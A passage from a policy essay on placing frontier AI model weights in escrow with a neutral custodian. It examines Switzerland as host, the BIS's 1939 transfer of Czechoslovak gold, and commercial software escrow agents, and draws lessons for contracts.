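In a war, the same duties could obstruct a release. Suppose Russia attacks Estonia, the United States cuts Estonia off from a model that is good at cyberattacks, and Estonia claims its copy from a Swiss vault. If the Swiss government is the custodian, Russia will call the release a delivery of war material. Switzerland might well agree, since in 2022 it cited neutrality when it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine. A private firm or an international body would have a better legal case for releasing the model. Switzerland could still ban such releases to both sides, but the ban would not affect Russia, which has no claim on the escrow. The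 agreement with the host state should state whether a beneficiary at war keeps its claim.

A state's neutrality policy covers the steps it takes, beyond its legal duties, to convince others that it would stay out of a future war. For example, Switzerland joins no military alliance, but its government decides case by case whether to adopt other countries' sanctions. The government can change such policies quickly, without amending a treaty.

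A state is neutral in reputation if other governments expect it to treat them impartially. Custody depends mostly on this kind of neutrality, because both sides must accept the host before any weights are deposited. An American company won't send its weights to a country that it expects to favour the EU, whatever the Hague Conventions require, and the EU won't pay for a claim on weights stored in a country that it expects to give in to Washington. Both want to know how the host would behave in a dispute between a supplier and its customers, and a record of staying out of wars is only indirect evidence of that.

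### Gretzinger's proposal for a Swiss institution

Gretzinger makes the fullest case for Switzerland in the July 2026 proposal discussed earlier for its dependence on American chips. States, and perhaps some regulated companies, would own and govern a new institution under a charter that no member, bloc or host could amend alone. The institution would have its legal seat in Switzerland, but its machines would be in the EU, close to hydroelectric, nuclear and solar power. They would run frontier models in protected hardware. Access to the EU's 450 million consumers would give AI companies a reason to take part.

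Since the weights would already be running there before a crisis, nobody would have to organise a release in a hurry. Gretzinger's main claim is that withdrawing a model would require a procedure that the company or government had agreed to, and would no longer be a decision for one company under one government.

The case for a Swiss seat rests on Switzerland's record as a host. In Gretzinger's view, declaring neutrality is not enough, because others judge a country by what it has done, and no other country has hosted all three of the Red Cross, the physics laboratory CERN and the Bank for International Settlements.

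Keeping the institution's seat in Switzerland and its servers in Sweden would make both harder to capture, because neither country's authorities could reach both. But the arrangement would add a second host state, and Sweden belongs to the EU, which was a party to the dispute in June 2026. That could make American depositors wary. Gretzinger also doesn't specify who would hold the decryption keys. If the AI companies held them, the risk of a cutoff would remain. If the institution kept them at its Swiss seat, its protection would depend on how well Switzerland withstood pressure.

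American export law applies to companies and their relationships, wherever the hardware is, so Gretzinger says an institution that served both Washington's and Beijing's partners would be "classified out of existence on its first day". He would therefore limit the Swiss institution to democracies at first. He admits that this makes it "allied infrastructure with a neutral charter", whereas the institutions he takes as models earned their credibility by serving adversaries too. He also thinks Swiss credibility has been falling since Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions in 2022, and notes that Swiss voters could reject a treaty. He advises drafting the charter and running pilots now, and founding the institution when a crisis creates the political will.

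Limiting the institution to democracies would do little harm to a weight escrow, because the most likely beneficiaries are American allies. But it would also make Switzerland's traditional advantage, its standing with both sides in a war, less useful, since these allies need a host that can refuse a request from the US government.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to the governments of some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. The story became public in February 2020, when journalists obtained a classified American history of the operation.

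The Swiss parliament's delegation for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel) then investigated what Swiss officials had known. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss foreign intelligence had learned in autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the firm and that it exported weak machines. Swiss intelligence kept the operation secret and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the codes too. It later secured this access with American consent. A member of the delegation told Swissinfo that Switzerland had benefited from the access, notably during a hostage affair in Libya.

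Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995. The intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the firm, and the police gave up without establishing who owned it. The GPDel found that no defence minister before the one in office in 2019 had learned of the operation. The delegation had asked about the police investigation several times in 1994, but nobody had told it about the operation either.

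The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, but it judged the cooperation lawful. In 2020, Swiss law still allowed Swiss intelligence to join a foreign service in using a Swiss company to spy on other countries. The delegation wanted ministers to weigh the political consequences first.

The Swiss Federal Council replied in *Fall Crypto AG* (2021) that it saw no breach of the Hague Convention, because Article 9 concerns restrictions that a state places on belligerents, and Switzerland had imposed none. If that is right, a custodian's clients can expect very little from legal neutrality. The Council also maintained that the affair had not damaged Swiss credibility, since hardly any foreign state had reacted. That is weak evidence, because a government that has just learned that others read its secret messages for decades has little reason to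 draw attention to it.

Weight escrow carries risks similar to those in the affair. If a custodian ran a model for foreign ministries, their questions would reveal much of what their coded telegrams once did, and American intelligence would want to read them. A custodian that the depositor's government secretly controlled could also pass every test for years and fail only when a beneficiary filed a claim. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality attracts honest customers, but the GPDel pointed out that it may also lead foreign intelligence services to seek out Swiss companies as cover.

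The Swiss authorities also bought machines from Crypto AG, and the GPDel believes they never received a weak one. They could examine the devices and influence their design. Beneficiaries of an escrow should likewise insist that their own experts can inspect the custodian's code, key-storage devices and ownership records. The agreement with the host state should also forbid its intelligence service from working through the custodian. Outside inspectors would need to check compliance with this ban, because ministers can't enforce it when their own officials hide the facts from them.

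### Sanctions against Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later, after some hesitation and under international pressure, Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. By the end of the year it had frozen about 7.5 billion francs of Russian assets.

Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries. In August 2022 it refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. However, Russia evidently still found Switzerland neutral enough for some purposes, since Swiss diplomats continued to represent Russia's interests in Georgia, as they had since 2009.

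A Russian owner could have lost access to a Swiss account within a week of the invasion of Ukraine, which should worry anyone who relies on Swiss neutrality to protect property there. But Swiss law allows the government to adopt sanctions only from the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's main trading partners, and only to uphold international law. The United States is one of those trading partners, so Switzerland could adopt American sanctions, but it would struggle to justify doing so merely to enforce an AI cutoff against Sweden.

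For an escrow limited to democracies, the 2022 decision hardly counts against Switzerland, since the US and the EU both wanted it. It matters more to a state that might face Western sanctions itself. China still has good working relations with Switzerland. In August 2026 the two countries agreed to abolish tariffs on 99.8% of Swiss exports after transition periods, according to Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026). But trading with Switzerland takes much less trust than depositing a frontier model there.

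### The American tariffs of 2025

On 7 August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, one of its highest rates for any country, according to Cassidy Levy's *US-Switzerland-Liechtenstein Framework Announced to Lower Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025). President Trump had announced the rate only a week earlier. Goods from Liechtenstein, which belongs to the Swiss customs area, faced a 15% tariff.

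After 99 days, the two governments agreed that Washington would lower its tariff on most Swiss goods to 15%. In return, Switzerland would drop its duties on American industrial goods and seafood, admit more American farm products, and encourage its companies to invest at least $200 billion in the United States over five years. These terms appear in SECO's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), which the Swiss economics ministry published.

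In the statement, the parties "intend to strengthen existing cooperation with regard to U.S. export controls and sanctions", which the White House listed among the U.S. gains in *The United States, Switzerland, and Liechtenstein Reach a Historic Trade Deal* (2025). This bears directly on escrow because export controls are the law that Washington would most likely use to block a release. The statement is not legally binding and doesn't oblige Switzerland to enforce any particular American order, but a Swiss minister who protected a custodian would go against the spirit of the deal.

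The settlement did not last. The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, and talks on a permanent agreement had produced no breakthrough by the end of June, as Swissinfo's *No breakthrough in Swiss-US trade dispute* (2026) reported. In November the US trade representative proposed new duties of up to 15% on Swiss goods, the same as for the EU, according to Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026). The US government can therefore reopen the tariff question whenever it wants something else from Switzerland.

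Switzerland's economic interests would weigh heavily against protecting a custodian. If the tariffs cover $25 billion of exports a year and trade stays the same, raising the rate from 15% to 39% adds $6 billion a year in duties. The twenty well-paid engineers discussed earlier would bring Switzerland about $10 million a year in salaries, one six-hundredth of that amount. To protect the custodian anyway, the government would have to care a great deal about its reputation as a host. It may, since Geneva alone is home to about forty international organisations.

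The tariffs were mainly about the American trade deficit, and Washington did not ask Switzerland to violate the immunity of an organisation on its soil. The weakening of Swiss bank secrecy is a closer precedent. In 2009, when American prosecutors threatened to indict the Swiss bank UBS, the Swiss regulator ordered it to hand over data on almost 300 clients without waiting for the courts. The government later agreed to process about 4,450 accounts. A treaty-based custodian would be better protected, because those clients were suspected tax cheats and UBS had no immunity, but Switzerland still gave up confidential records it had long promised to protect.

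A custodian can reduce this risk if its releases don't require any action by the Swiss government. Swiss ministers could then truthfully tell the US government that they had no control over the decision.

### The vote of September 2026

On 27 September 2026 the Swiss voted on an initiative to write a stricter, "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the proposal would have barred the country from cooperating with a military alliance unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. Supporters, led by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, argued that Switzerland had moved too close to the EU and NATO, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland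 be?* (2026).

Every canton and 70.1% of voters rejected the initiative (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026).

The government interpreted the result as support for flexibility. "This result is not a vote against neutrality," said the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, quoted in Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). Switzerland would continue to decide on sanctions case by case. Most of the Swiss press agreed, and Le Temps wrote that voters had chosen a pragmatic approach that lets the government adapt to events.

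A foreign government could reasonably see the rejection of the neutrality initiative as a refusal to give a legal guarantee. The constitution has mentioned neutrality since 1848, but the government and parliament decide what it requires, and voters declined to limit that discretion. Ruberry (2026), in *Swiss vote down neutrality measures*, described the result as a boost to NATO's efforts to counter Moscow, a description that would not fit a vote for impartiality. Voters' motives were mixed, and Swissinfo's analysis attributes the defeat partly to doubts about the backers' real aims.

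The guarantee in the rejected text would have given little protection to an escrow that serves American allies. It would have banned only sanctions against states at war, so the government could still have obstructed a custodian during a peacetime dispute between Washington and Brussels. It might also have made hosting harder, since opponents could have attacked an escrow for NATO members as cooperation with a military alliance. The guarantee would have mattered more to a state outside the Western alliances, which now knows that Switzerland may join sanctions against it if it goes to war.

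A custodian could get more useful protection from a host agreement like the IAEA's with Kazakhstan. The Swiss government can conclude such agreements on its own authority. If Switzerland also joined the custodian, 50,000 citizens could demand a referendum on the treaty. Hosting the custodian without joining it would be quicker and safer.

### Computing power, the Red Cross and CERN

Switzerland has more AI expertise than most countries of nine million people. Its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus, a language model released in 2025 with open weights, training data and methods. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, presents it as public infrastructure that any country can build on. Apertus is far from the frontier, though. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the two-trillion-parameter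 model in the earlier example. Apertus matters to a custodian mainly because it means Switzerland has engineers who know how to train and run a large model, few of whom have ever worked for a likely depositor.

The Swiss national supercomputer, Alps in Lugano, has 10,752 NVIDIA chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each. The emergency service for 50,000 simultaneous users described earlier needed 1,600 chips with twice that memory. On Alps it would take at least 3,200 chips, or 30% of the machine. Switzerland could therefore run a frontier model for a mid-sized country if it were willing to displace almost a third of the machine's scientific users for the duration. It could not do the same for the whole EU, which is reason enough for Gretzinger's plan to put the machines elsewhere.

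The International Committee of the Red Cross in Geneva is the best evidence for Switzerland as a host. It visits prisoners and traces missing people on both sides of wars, and it continued to work in both Russia and Ukraine after Switzerland adopted sanctions against Russia. An organisation can evidently keep its reputation for neutrality even when its host state is seen as less neutral than before. Only Swiss citizens may sit on the committee's governing assembly, so the warring parties have no vote. They accept the committee because of how it has behaved for more than 160 years.

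CERN is a weaker precedent than Gretzinger suggests. The laboratory, on the border between France and Switzerland, did bring together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. But in 2024 its member states ended cooperation with Russia and Belarus because of the invasion of Ukraine, and several hundred scientists lost their access. The Swiss location made no difference, because the member states decide whom CERN works with. A custodian governed by member states would be only as neutral as those states, wherever it was based. CERN also publishes its results, so it has little experience of keeping the kind of secret a custodian would have to keep.

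### Singapore, Austria and a Gulf state

No government has publicly said whether it would trust a particular country with frontier weights, so the last two columns of the table are guesses.

| Host state | Position | Who would probably accept it | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanently neutral; outside the EU and NATO | American companies; most European states | Russia; states that expect Western sanctions |
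| Austria | Neutral by law since 1955; in the EU since 1995 | EU states | American depositors, when the EU is a claimant |
| Singapore | Not formally neutral; close ties with Washington and Beijing | American companies; many Asian states | Beneficiaries that fear American control over its chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Not formally neutral; hosts American forces | American companies with data centres there; states in Africa and South Asia | European parliaments; anyone worried about war in the region |

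Austria has long hosted the IAEA, and its EU membership protects it from some economic pressure, because the United States can't easily single it out for tariffs. But Austria must follow EU law, so an American company might regard a vault in Vienna as controlled by the EU, which could itself be a claimant. Austria would be a more natural host for a dispute in which the EU had no stake, such as a claim by Chile.

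Singapore has excellent data centres and a reputation for enforcing contracts. It has no tradition of neutrality, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its practical weakness is that the American chip rule of November 2026 covers it, so the US government could stop a custodian there from replacing or adding machines, although storing keys and encrypted weights does not require those chips.

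The Emirates have money, energy and large AI data centres, and they have arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. They could run a model for tens of millions of people more easily than the other three hosts. But Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf during the hostilities of 2026, on the grounds that the machines supported one side's military operations. The resulting failures disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A Gulf vault could hold one of several copies, but a beneficiary that relied on it alone could lose the weights in a war it was not fighting.

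## A body owned by central banks: the BIS and the Czechoslovak gold of 1939

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, also in Switzerland, has kept valuables for governments since 1930. It is the type of custodian that central banks own, technicians run and treaties protect, and that follows its clients' orders without judging their politics. These qualities helped Germany take 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold in March 1939, yet a state worried about political interference might think them ideal in a custodian for AI weights.

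Governments founded the BIS to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. Those payments soon collapsed, and it became a bank for central banks. Today 63 central banks own it, and their countries produce about 95% of world output. Under agreements of 1930 and 1936, governments promised not to seize its assets or interfere with them. That protection can work well against private claimants. In 2010, Switzerland's highest court refused to let Argentina's creditors seize reserves that the Argentine central bank kept at the BIS.

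### Gold in another bank's vault

The BIS had no vault for gold before the war and still had none in 1997, according to its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997). Central banks in London, Amsterdam, Bern and other cities stored gold for it. Clients could have an "earmarked" account, from which the BIS had to return the exact bars they had deposited, or a "sight" account, for which it owed them only bars of the same type and total weight.

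A client could also place gold in London under the BIS's name. The Czechoslovak central bank then sent its orders to the BIS, which sent its own orders to the Bank of England. This was convenient because clients could swap gold in one city for gold in another without moving any bars. But the Bank of England, which held the bars, dealt only with the BIS and had no obligation to Czechoslovakia.

Czechoslovakia used both methods. Michálek (2017), in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, reports that in March 1939 the country's National Bank held 55,045 kg of gold at the Bank of England, with 26,736 kg in its own name and 28,309 kg through the BIS.

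### The two orders of 18 March

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. The next day, the British finance minister, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that he had asked the Bank of England not to make exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold without consulting the government (Hansard 1939, the record of parliamentary debates). On 18 March the National Bank issued two orders under German pressure.

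| | Order to the BIS | Order to the Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of gold | 23,087 kg | 26,736 kg |
| Name on the London account | BIS | National Bank of Czechoslovakia |
| Recipient | The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank | BIS |
| Result | London moved the gold on 21 and 22 March | London did not move the gold |
| Later compensation | Shares of recovered gold in 1948 and 1982 | About £8 million from Britain after the war |

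The second order sent the gold to the BIS rather than to Berlin, probably because the treaties would have protected it from the British government once it was in the BIS's name, and a further order could then have sent it to the Reichsbank.

Michálek reports that the National Bank secretly told the British embassy that it had acted under duress, and that Prague asked the British not to carry out the order. The BIS doubted whether its client was acting freely but passed the order on anyway.

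The BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997) shows that the Reichsbank quickly swapped 17.2 tonnes of gold in London for gold in Amsterdam and Brussels, on 23 and 24 March. About 14 tonnes left those two cities for Berlin between 1 and 3 April. The BIS organised both the swaps and the transport. Its lists do not label the gold as Czechoslovak, but the dates and amounts fit.

British and Czech sources give different figures for the transfer. The Bank of England recorded about £5.6 million, while members of Parliament spoke of £6 million. Gold cost roughly £7.40 an ounce at the time, so 23,087 kg was worth about £5.5 million, and all three figures evidently refer to the same gold. The Bank recorded that about £4 million of it, or about 16.5 tonnes, went to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, which is close to the BIS's figure for the swaps. The Reichsbank sold the rest in London.

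The order to the BIS left 5,222 kg of the indirect deposit in London. On 24 August 1939 the BIS shipped exactly that weight to Bern and Amsterdam for the Czechoslovak bank.

### Who could have stopped the transfer

The BIS could have waited before acting on the order. Its own history says it "later transpired" that the National Bank had signed under duress. It is hard to accept that this only became clear later, since German troops were in Prague when the order arrived and the BIS had doubts at the time.

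The Bank of England could have consulted the government, as Simon had asked it to. The best evidence of what the Bank knew is Osborne and Allport's *War History of the Bank of England*, an internal draft abandoned in 1950. The *War History* defends the Bank's conduct but admits that the Bank was "fairly sure" the gold came from a Czechoslovak account and believed the gold was going to the Reichsbank. On 5 June, Simon told Parliament (Hansard) that the Bank did not know whose gold it held for the BIS, which is what the Bank had told him.

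By 22 March, the governor of the Bank of France had telephoned Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, to propose that they protest jointly and ask the BIS's president not to transfer any Czechoslovak assets before the next board meeting. Norman, who sat on the BIS's board, refused to do either. He thought it would be "wrong and dangerous" for the BIS's future if directors tried to influence its president for political reasons. Most of the gold had left the Czechoslovak account the day before, but a protest might still have delayed the swaps and the shipments to Berlin.

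The French government approached London on 24 March. Simon said he would have stopped the transfer if the treaties had allowed it. He also told Parliament that Britain could not end the BIS's immunities without the consent of every government that had signed the agreements (Hansard). Germany had signed them, so it could veto any change. Harold Macmillan, a future prime minister, suggested taking the matter to the tribunal provided for in the 1930 convention. Simon replied that he knew of no legal dispute.

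In late May, almost two months after the gold had gone to Berlin, members of Parliament debated how to stop the transfer. The Financial News reported that nine members from nearly all parties spoke in one debate, and none approved of handing over the gold. The US Treasury secretary kept the article in his *Diary, Book 199* (1939).

Even after this uproar, the Bank of England did not want to keep the BIS waiting. On 1 June it received BIS orders concerning gold that the Reichsbank had sent to London. It consulted Simon, who wanted advice from the government's lawyers. The BIS complained that the delay would be inconvenient because payments were due the next day, and the Bank carried out the orders without waiting for the lawyers.

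The treaties were less of an obstacle once Britain was at war. In September 1939 the government told the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS order that might benefit the enemy, and to consult the Treasury about every order. Norman objected that this contradicted what the government had told Parliament in June. A custodian can expect the same from its host state, which may respect the custodian's immunity until the host's own security is at stake.

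### Recovering the gold

In 1946 the United States, Britain and France set up a commission to divide the gold recovered from Germany among the countries it had robbed, in proportion to their losses. Czechoslovakia claimed about 45.5 tonnes, half of which Germany had taken through the BIS.

The commission questioned the claim for years. It wanted proof that the National Bank had owned the gold and had given it up under pressure. It also asked about the Reichsmarks that Germany had credited to the National Bank for part of the gold. Josef Malík, one of the two officials who signed the order to the BIS, had escaped to Paris and written to the BIS president in October 1939 that both officials had acted under duress. Malík was dead by 1948, so Czechoslovakia had to submit the letter in place of his testimony.

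Czechoslovakia received 6,074 kg of gold in May 1948, about 13% of its claim. The commission finished its inquiries in 1958, but the United States blocked further payment because it wanted compensation for American property that Czechoslovakia had nationalised. According to the Czech National Bank's *The CNB's gold*, the largest part of the recovered gold arrived only in 1982, 43 years after the transfer.

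In 1955 the Czechoslovak finance ministry considered suing the BIS. It thought the BIS was responsible but saw little chance of winning. The legal deadlines had probably passed or soon would, and a Swiss court might doubt whether the communist state bank was the legal successor of the joint-stock company that had deposited the gold. An escrow contract should therefore specify who inherits a claim if the beneficiary's government or institutions change.

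The gold held directly at the Bank of England neither reached Germany nor returned to Prague. The Czechoslovak government in exile gave Britain control of it, and Britain later paid about £8 million, which Czechoslovakia spent on British goods. Britain had also intended from the start to use blocked Czechoslovak assets to pay British creditors. A host state that saves a deposit from an occupier may similarly want to benefit from the deposit.

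Compensation of this kind suits gold because one bar can replace another, even decades later. A state that lost control of escrowed weights could receive money, but nobody could take the model back from the occupier.

### Was neutrality to blame?

Simon defended the transfer by arguing that London would soon lose its place in world banking "if banks do not obey the cheques and orders of their customers" (Hansard). This is a serious argument, because if the BIS had refused orders from governments it disapproved of, every client would have had to wonder whether the BIS would refuse its orders too. Beneficiaries of a weight escrow would likewise not want a custodian that reviewed their foreign policy before each release.

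A custodian can judge whether a client gave an order freely without judging whether the client deserves the gold, just as a bank clerk can see that a customer is being held at gunpoint without knowing the customer's politics. The BIS's narrow idea of neutrality, under which it carried out any order with the right signatures, caused the wrongful release. Obeying the order was not neutral between its clients, since it helped the Reichsbank at the National Bank's expense. The BIS could have delayed orders from any bank under foreign occupation and still treated all its clients equally.

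The BIS became less rigid during the war. From 1940–41 it withheld the dividends due to the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the Baltic states. But it was inconsistent, and from 1941 to 1944 it paid the dividends of the Dutch and Czech central banks through the Reichsbank.

The two orders of 18 March came from the same client under the same coercion, but went to different custodians. The Bank of England kept the gold deposited directly with it because the government had frozen Czechoslovak assets, first by request and then by law, not because it had better principles than the BIS. UK Parliament's *Czecho-Slovakia (Restrictions on Banking Accounts) Act, 1939* made it illegal to part with gold held for Czechoslovak bodies without the Treasury's consent. There was no such freeze after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and the Bank of England handed over the gold it held in the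 names of Austrian banks, according to Time's *Foreign News*. Britain could protect gold that the Bank held directly, but this depended on the government choosing to do so.

The freeze does not seem to have ruined London's reputation as a place to keep gold. The Czech National Bank still stores most of its gold there. The BIS, by contrast, nearly closed. In July 1944 an Allied conference at Bretton Woods recommended liquidating it as soon as possible, but European central bankers saved it by lobbying. The BIS attributes the recommendation to the creation of the World Bank and the IMF, which seemed to make it redundant, but the Bank of England's history traces the hostility towards the BIS to the Czechoslovak gold.

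### Orders given under duress

Following clients' orders is even riskier for a weight custodian, because it has two kinds of client who want opposite things in a cutoff. If the depositor could order the custodian to delete the weights, the US government could compel an American company to give that order just before cutting off Sweden. Unlike Prague's bankers in 1939, the company would be obeying its own country's law, but the custodian would again receive a genuine order signed under compulsion. The contract should therefore allow the depositor to delete a deposit only after a notice period, and never while a claim is pending.

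The beneficiary's officials could also act under duress. If Russia occupied Estonia and forced its officials to claim a model from the escrow, their signatures would still be valid. The custodian could therefore give each official two passwords, the second of which would appear to work normally but secretly freeze the claim. If each official independently had a 30% chance of daring to use it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 51% with two signatories and 83% with five. The second password would warn the custodian directly, whereas Prague's secret warning in 1939 went to the British, who said they had no power to stop the transfer.

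An occupier would probably know that such passwords existed and might threaten the officials' families. A spy among the officials could also use one to block an honest claim. A warning should therefore freeze the claim for only a few days, while the custodian talks to officials living abroad whom the beneficiary has named in advance.

A waiting period helps even if nobody dares to give a warning. The first transfer came only three days after the order to the BIS. A seven-day wait would have left time for both French protests to arrive. But a week's delay would hurt a beneficiary that needed the model during a short cutoff like the one in June 2026. The custodian could apply the longer wait only to unusual orders, such as requests to send the weights to a new recipient or replace the authorized signers. Sweden could still get quick service on machines it had registered years earlier. Germany's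 order would have had to wait, because it sent the gold to another country's central bank.

The contract should also suspend a beneficiary's claim automatically when foreign troops control its capital. A rule that applied only in wartime would not be enough. In December 1939 the BIS announced that it would no longer hold gold in its own name for one country at war in the territory of its enemy. That rule would not have protected the Czechoslovak gold, because Britain and Germany were still at peace in March 1939. An occupied country may need the model more than ever, so its government in exile should be able to restore the claim if most of the other beneficiaries still recognise that government.

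Finally, everyone who stores weights or keys for the custodian should know which states have a claim on them. In 1939 the Bank of England had guessed whose gold it was, but it could say officially that it dealt only with the BIS. If a custodian rented storage from a data centre under its own name, the operator could use the same excuse. Secrecy does offer some protection, because a hostile government can target a deposit more easily if it knows who the beneficiary is. The custodian could therefore keep the list of beneficiaries from the public but show it to the storage company, the key holders and the beneficiaries themselves. It should also tell all of them immediately about any transfer, because in 1939 people were still trying in May to stop a transfer that had been made in March.

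### The BIS since 2022

The BIS served a client in 1939 despite a French protest, but a client can no longer assume that it will follow orders whatever other governments think. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its services and meetings because many of its owners' governments had imposed sanctions. It also said that it would not help anyone evade sanctions.

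The BIS was also working on mBridge, a system for international payments in digital money issued by central banks. Its partners were the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and later Saudi Arabia. Because mBridge could bypass the dollar, some Western officials worried that it might help countries evade sanctions. The BIS left the project on 31 October 2024, a week after a summit in Russia where President Putin promoted alternatives to Western payment systems. Agustín Carstens, who then led the BIS, said the project was ready to continue without it and that politics had played no part. That may be true, but other governments could reasonably suspect that the BIS avoids projects that might anger Washington.

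Neither case shows what the BIS would do if the United States cut off an ally from an AI model. Most of the BIS's leading owners agreed about Russia, but a dispute between the United States and Europe would divide them, including the six countries with permanent seats on its board. The BIS does much of its business in dollars, and its staff are used to avoiding open conflict among central banks. It would probably delay a decision, which for a beneficiary would amount to a wrongful refusal.

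The BIS also lacks the technical skills. It has experts in payment systems but has never run a frontier model. It might store weights the way it stores gold, in its own name with another custodian, which would recreate the chain of custody that failed in 1939. A new custodian could copy the BIS's treaty immunities, but not its rule that a valid signature is enough to authorize a transfer. It could also let central banks hold key shares, since they are used to guarding secrets and following precise procedures.

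The BIS itself would be better suited to holding a beneficiary's payments for a released model until the company could accept them. It did similar work in the 1930s as trustee for Germany's international loans. If the US government pressed the BIS to withhold the money, the company would be paid late, but the beneficiary would already have the model.

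## Private escrow agents

The BIS has never handed over technology in an emergency, but several private companies do this as a business. A commercial escrow agent is a company that holds a copy of a supplier's technology under a three-party contract with the supplier and a customer, and must release it to the customer if certain events occur. This definition includes a law firm that keeps source code in its safe under such a contract, even if it does so only once, but excludes a firm that only backs up the supplier's files, because that firm has no obligation to the customer.

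### Storing, testing and releasing software

Escode, based in Manchester, is one of the largest agents. The British private equity firm TDR Capital bought it in May 2026 and reports that Escode has 275 staff, more than 9,000 customers, and operations in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia (TDR Capital, 2026).

The supplier deposits its source code, along with the passwords and instructions needed to turn it into a working program. The *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) from Escrow London, a smaller British agent, gives the supplier 20 business days to make the first deposit and requires another after each new release.

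The customer can pay the agent to test the deposit. Iron Mountain, an American company whose escrow business is now part of Escode, sold four levels of testing. Escode's *Escrow verification services FAQ* still describes them. The agent could list the files, compile them, compare the result with the program the customer was using, or run the rebuilt software in full. Iron Mountain found that more than 76% of the deposits it analysed were incomplete. It needed the developer's help to compile 92% of those it examined, and 38% of verified deposits had no build instructions. The figures are old and come from a company selling tests, but they are a warning for weight escrow because the developer may be forbidden to help during a cutoff.

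Escode's highest level of testing addresses this problem by having staff rebuild the application and the systems it runs on using only what is in escrow (Escode's *Independent Build & Replicate Verification*). In its simpler rebuild service, the consultant also records every fix made along the way (Escode's *Independent Build Verification*). A weight custodian should do both. It would have no source code to compile, but it would need far more expensive machines. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* offers a basic analysis of a deposit for $1,095. The 16 chips needed to run the two-trillion-parameter model described earlier would cost about 500 times that much each year.

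Escode's *Negotiating a Software Escrow Agreement* lists bankruptcy, administration (a British insolvency procedure) and failure to maintain the software as the standard release events. The parties can add others, and a weight escrow would have to add a government-ordered cutoff. Otherwise, the company could argue that obeying the law did not breach its contract.

The usual timetable would also be too slow. The table applies Escrow London's template to the June 2026 cutoff, assuming the EU had such a contract and the loss of service counted as a failure to support the product.

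| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The EU tells the company that service has failed | None | Monday 15 June |
| The company may restore service | 10 business days | Until 29 June |
| The EU files its claim with the agent | None | 30 June, when Washington lifted the controls |
| The company may object | 10 business days | Until 14 July |
| The agent releases the deposit | 10 business days | By 28 July |

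The company can stop the release by sending a certificate that no default has occurred or that it has fixed the problem. The agent then keeps the deposit until both sides agree or an arbitrator in London decides. The agent has no duty to check the facts or even the signatures. This suits a dispute over payroll software, but with model weights it would let the depositor's government block a release by ordering the company to send the certificate. A weight escrow would need a shorter timetable and someone other than the depositor to judge objections.

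### Agents that accept AI models

At least one agent, Codekeeper, now advertises escrow for AI. Its *What is AI escrow?* lists foundation models, their weights and training data among the things a customer can protect. The company says it rebuilds the system in an isolated environment and checks that the models load correctly (Codekeeper's *AI Escrow*). If the supplier fails, Codekeeper can also keep the rented AI chips paid for and running for an agreed period while the customer's engineers recover the system.

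Codekeeper aims its service at customers of small AI suppliers. It uses the example of Builder.ai, a company once valued at $1.5 billion that entered insolvency in 2025. Much of what a small supplier can deposit is prompts, settings and software built around a model. If the model belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI, the supplier has no weights to deposit.

It is unclear how large a model an agent would accept. An agent that checked only that a model loads could not tell the current version from last year's, and no agent is known to have tested a frontier model from a deposit. An agent could hire engineers and rent chips to do this testing, but it would be a new business for them.

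### Escrow for internet domain registries

The internet's domain names are the best large-scale example of commercial escrow. A registry is a company that runs a top-level domain, such as .org, and keeps the database of names registered under it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the system, requires the registries it has contracts with to deposit their data with an outside agent.

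ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement Redline* (2026) requires the registry to send the agent a full copy of its data every Sunday before midnight UTC. On the other six days, the registry sends either another full copy or the changes since the last deposit. It signs each file and encrypts it so that only the agent can read it. Within 24 hours, the agent must check the signature, decrypt the file, compare it with a published format and report the result to ICANN. The registry also sends ICANN its own statement that the deposit is complete, so ICANN will notice if the two disagree.

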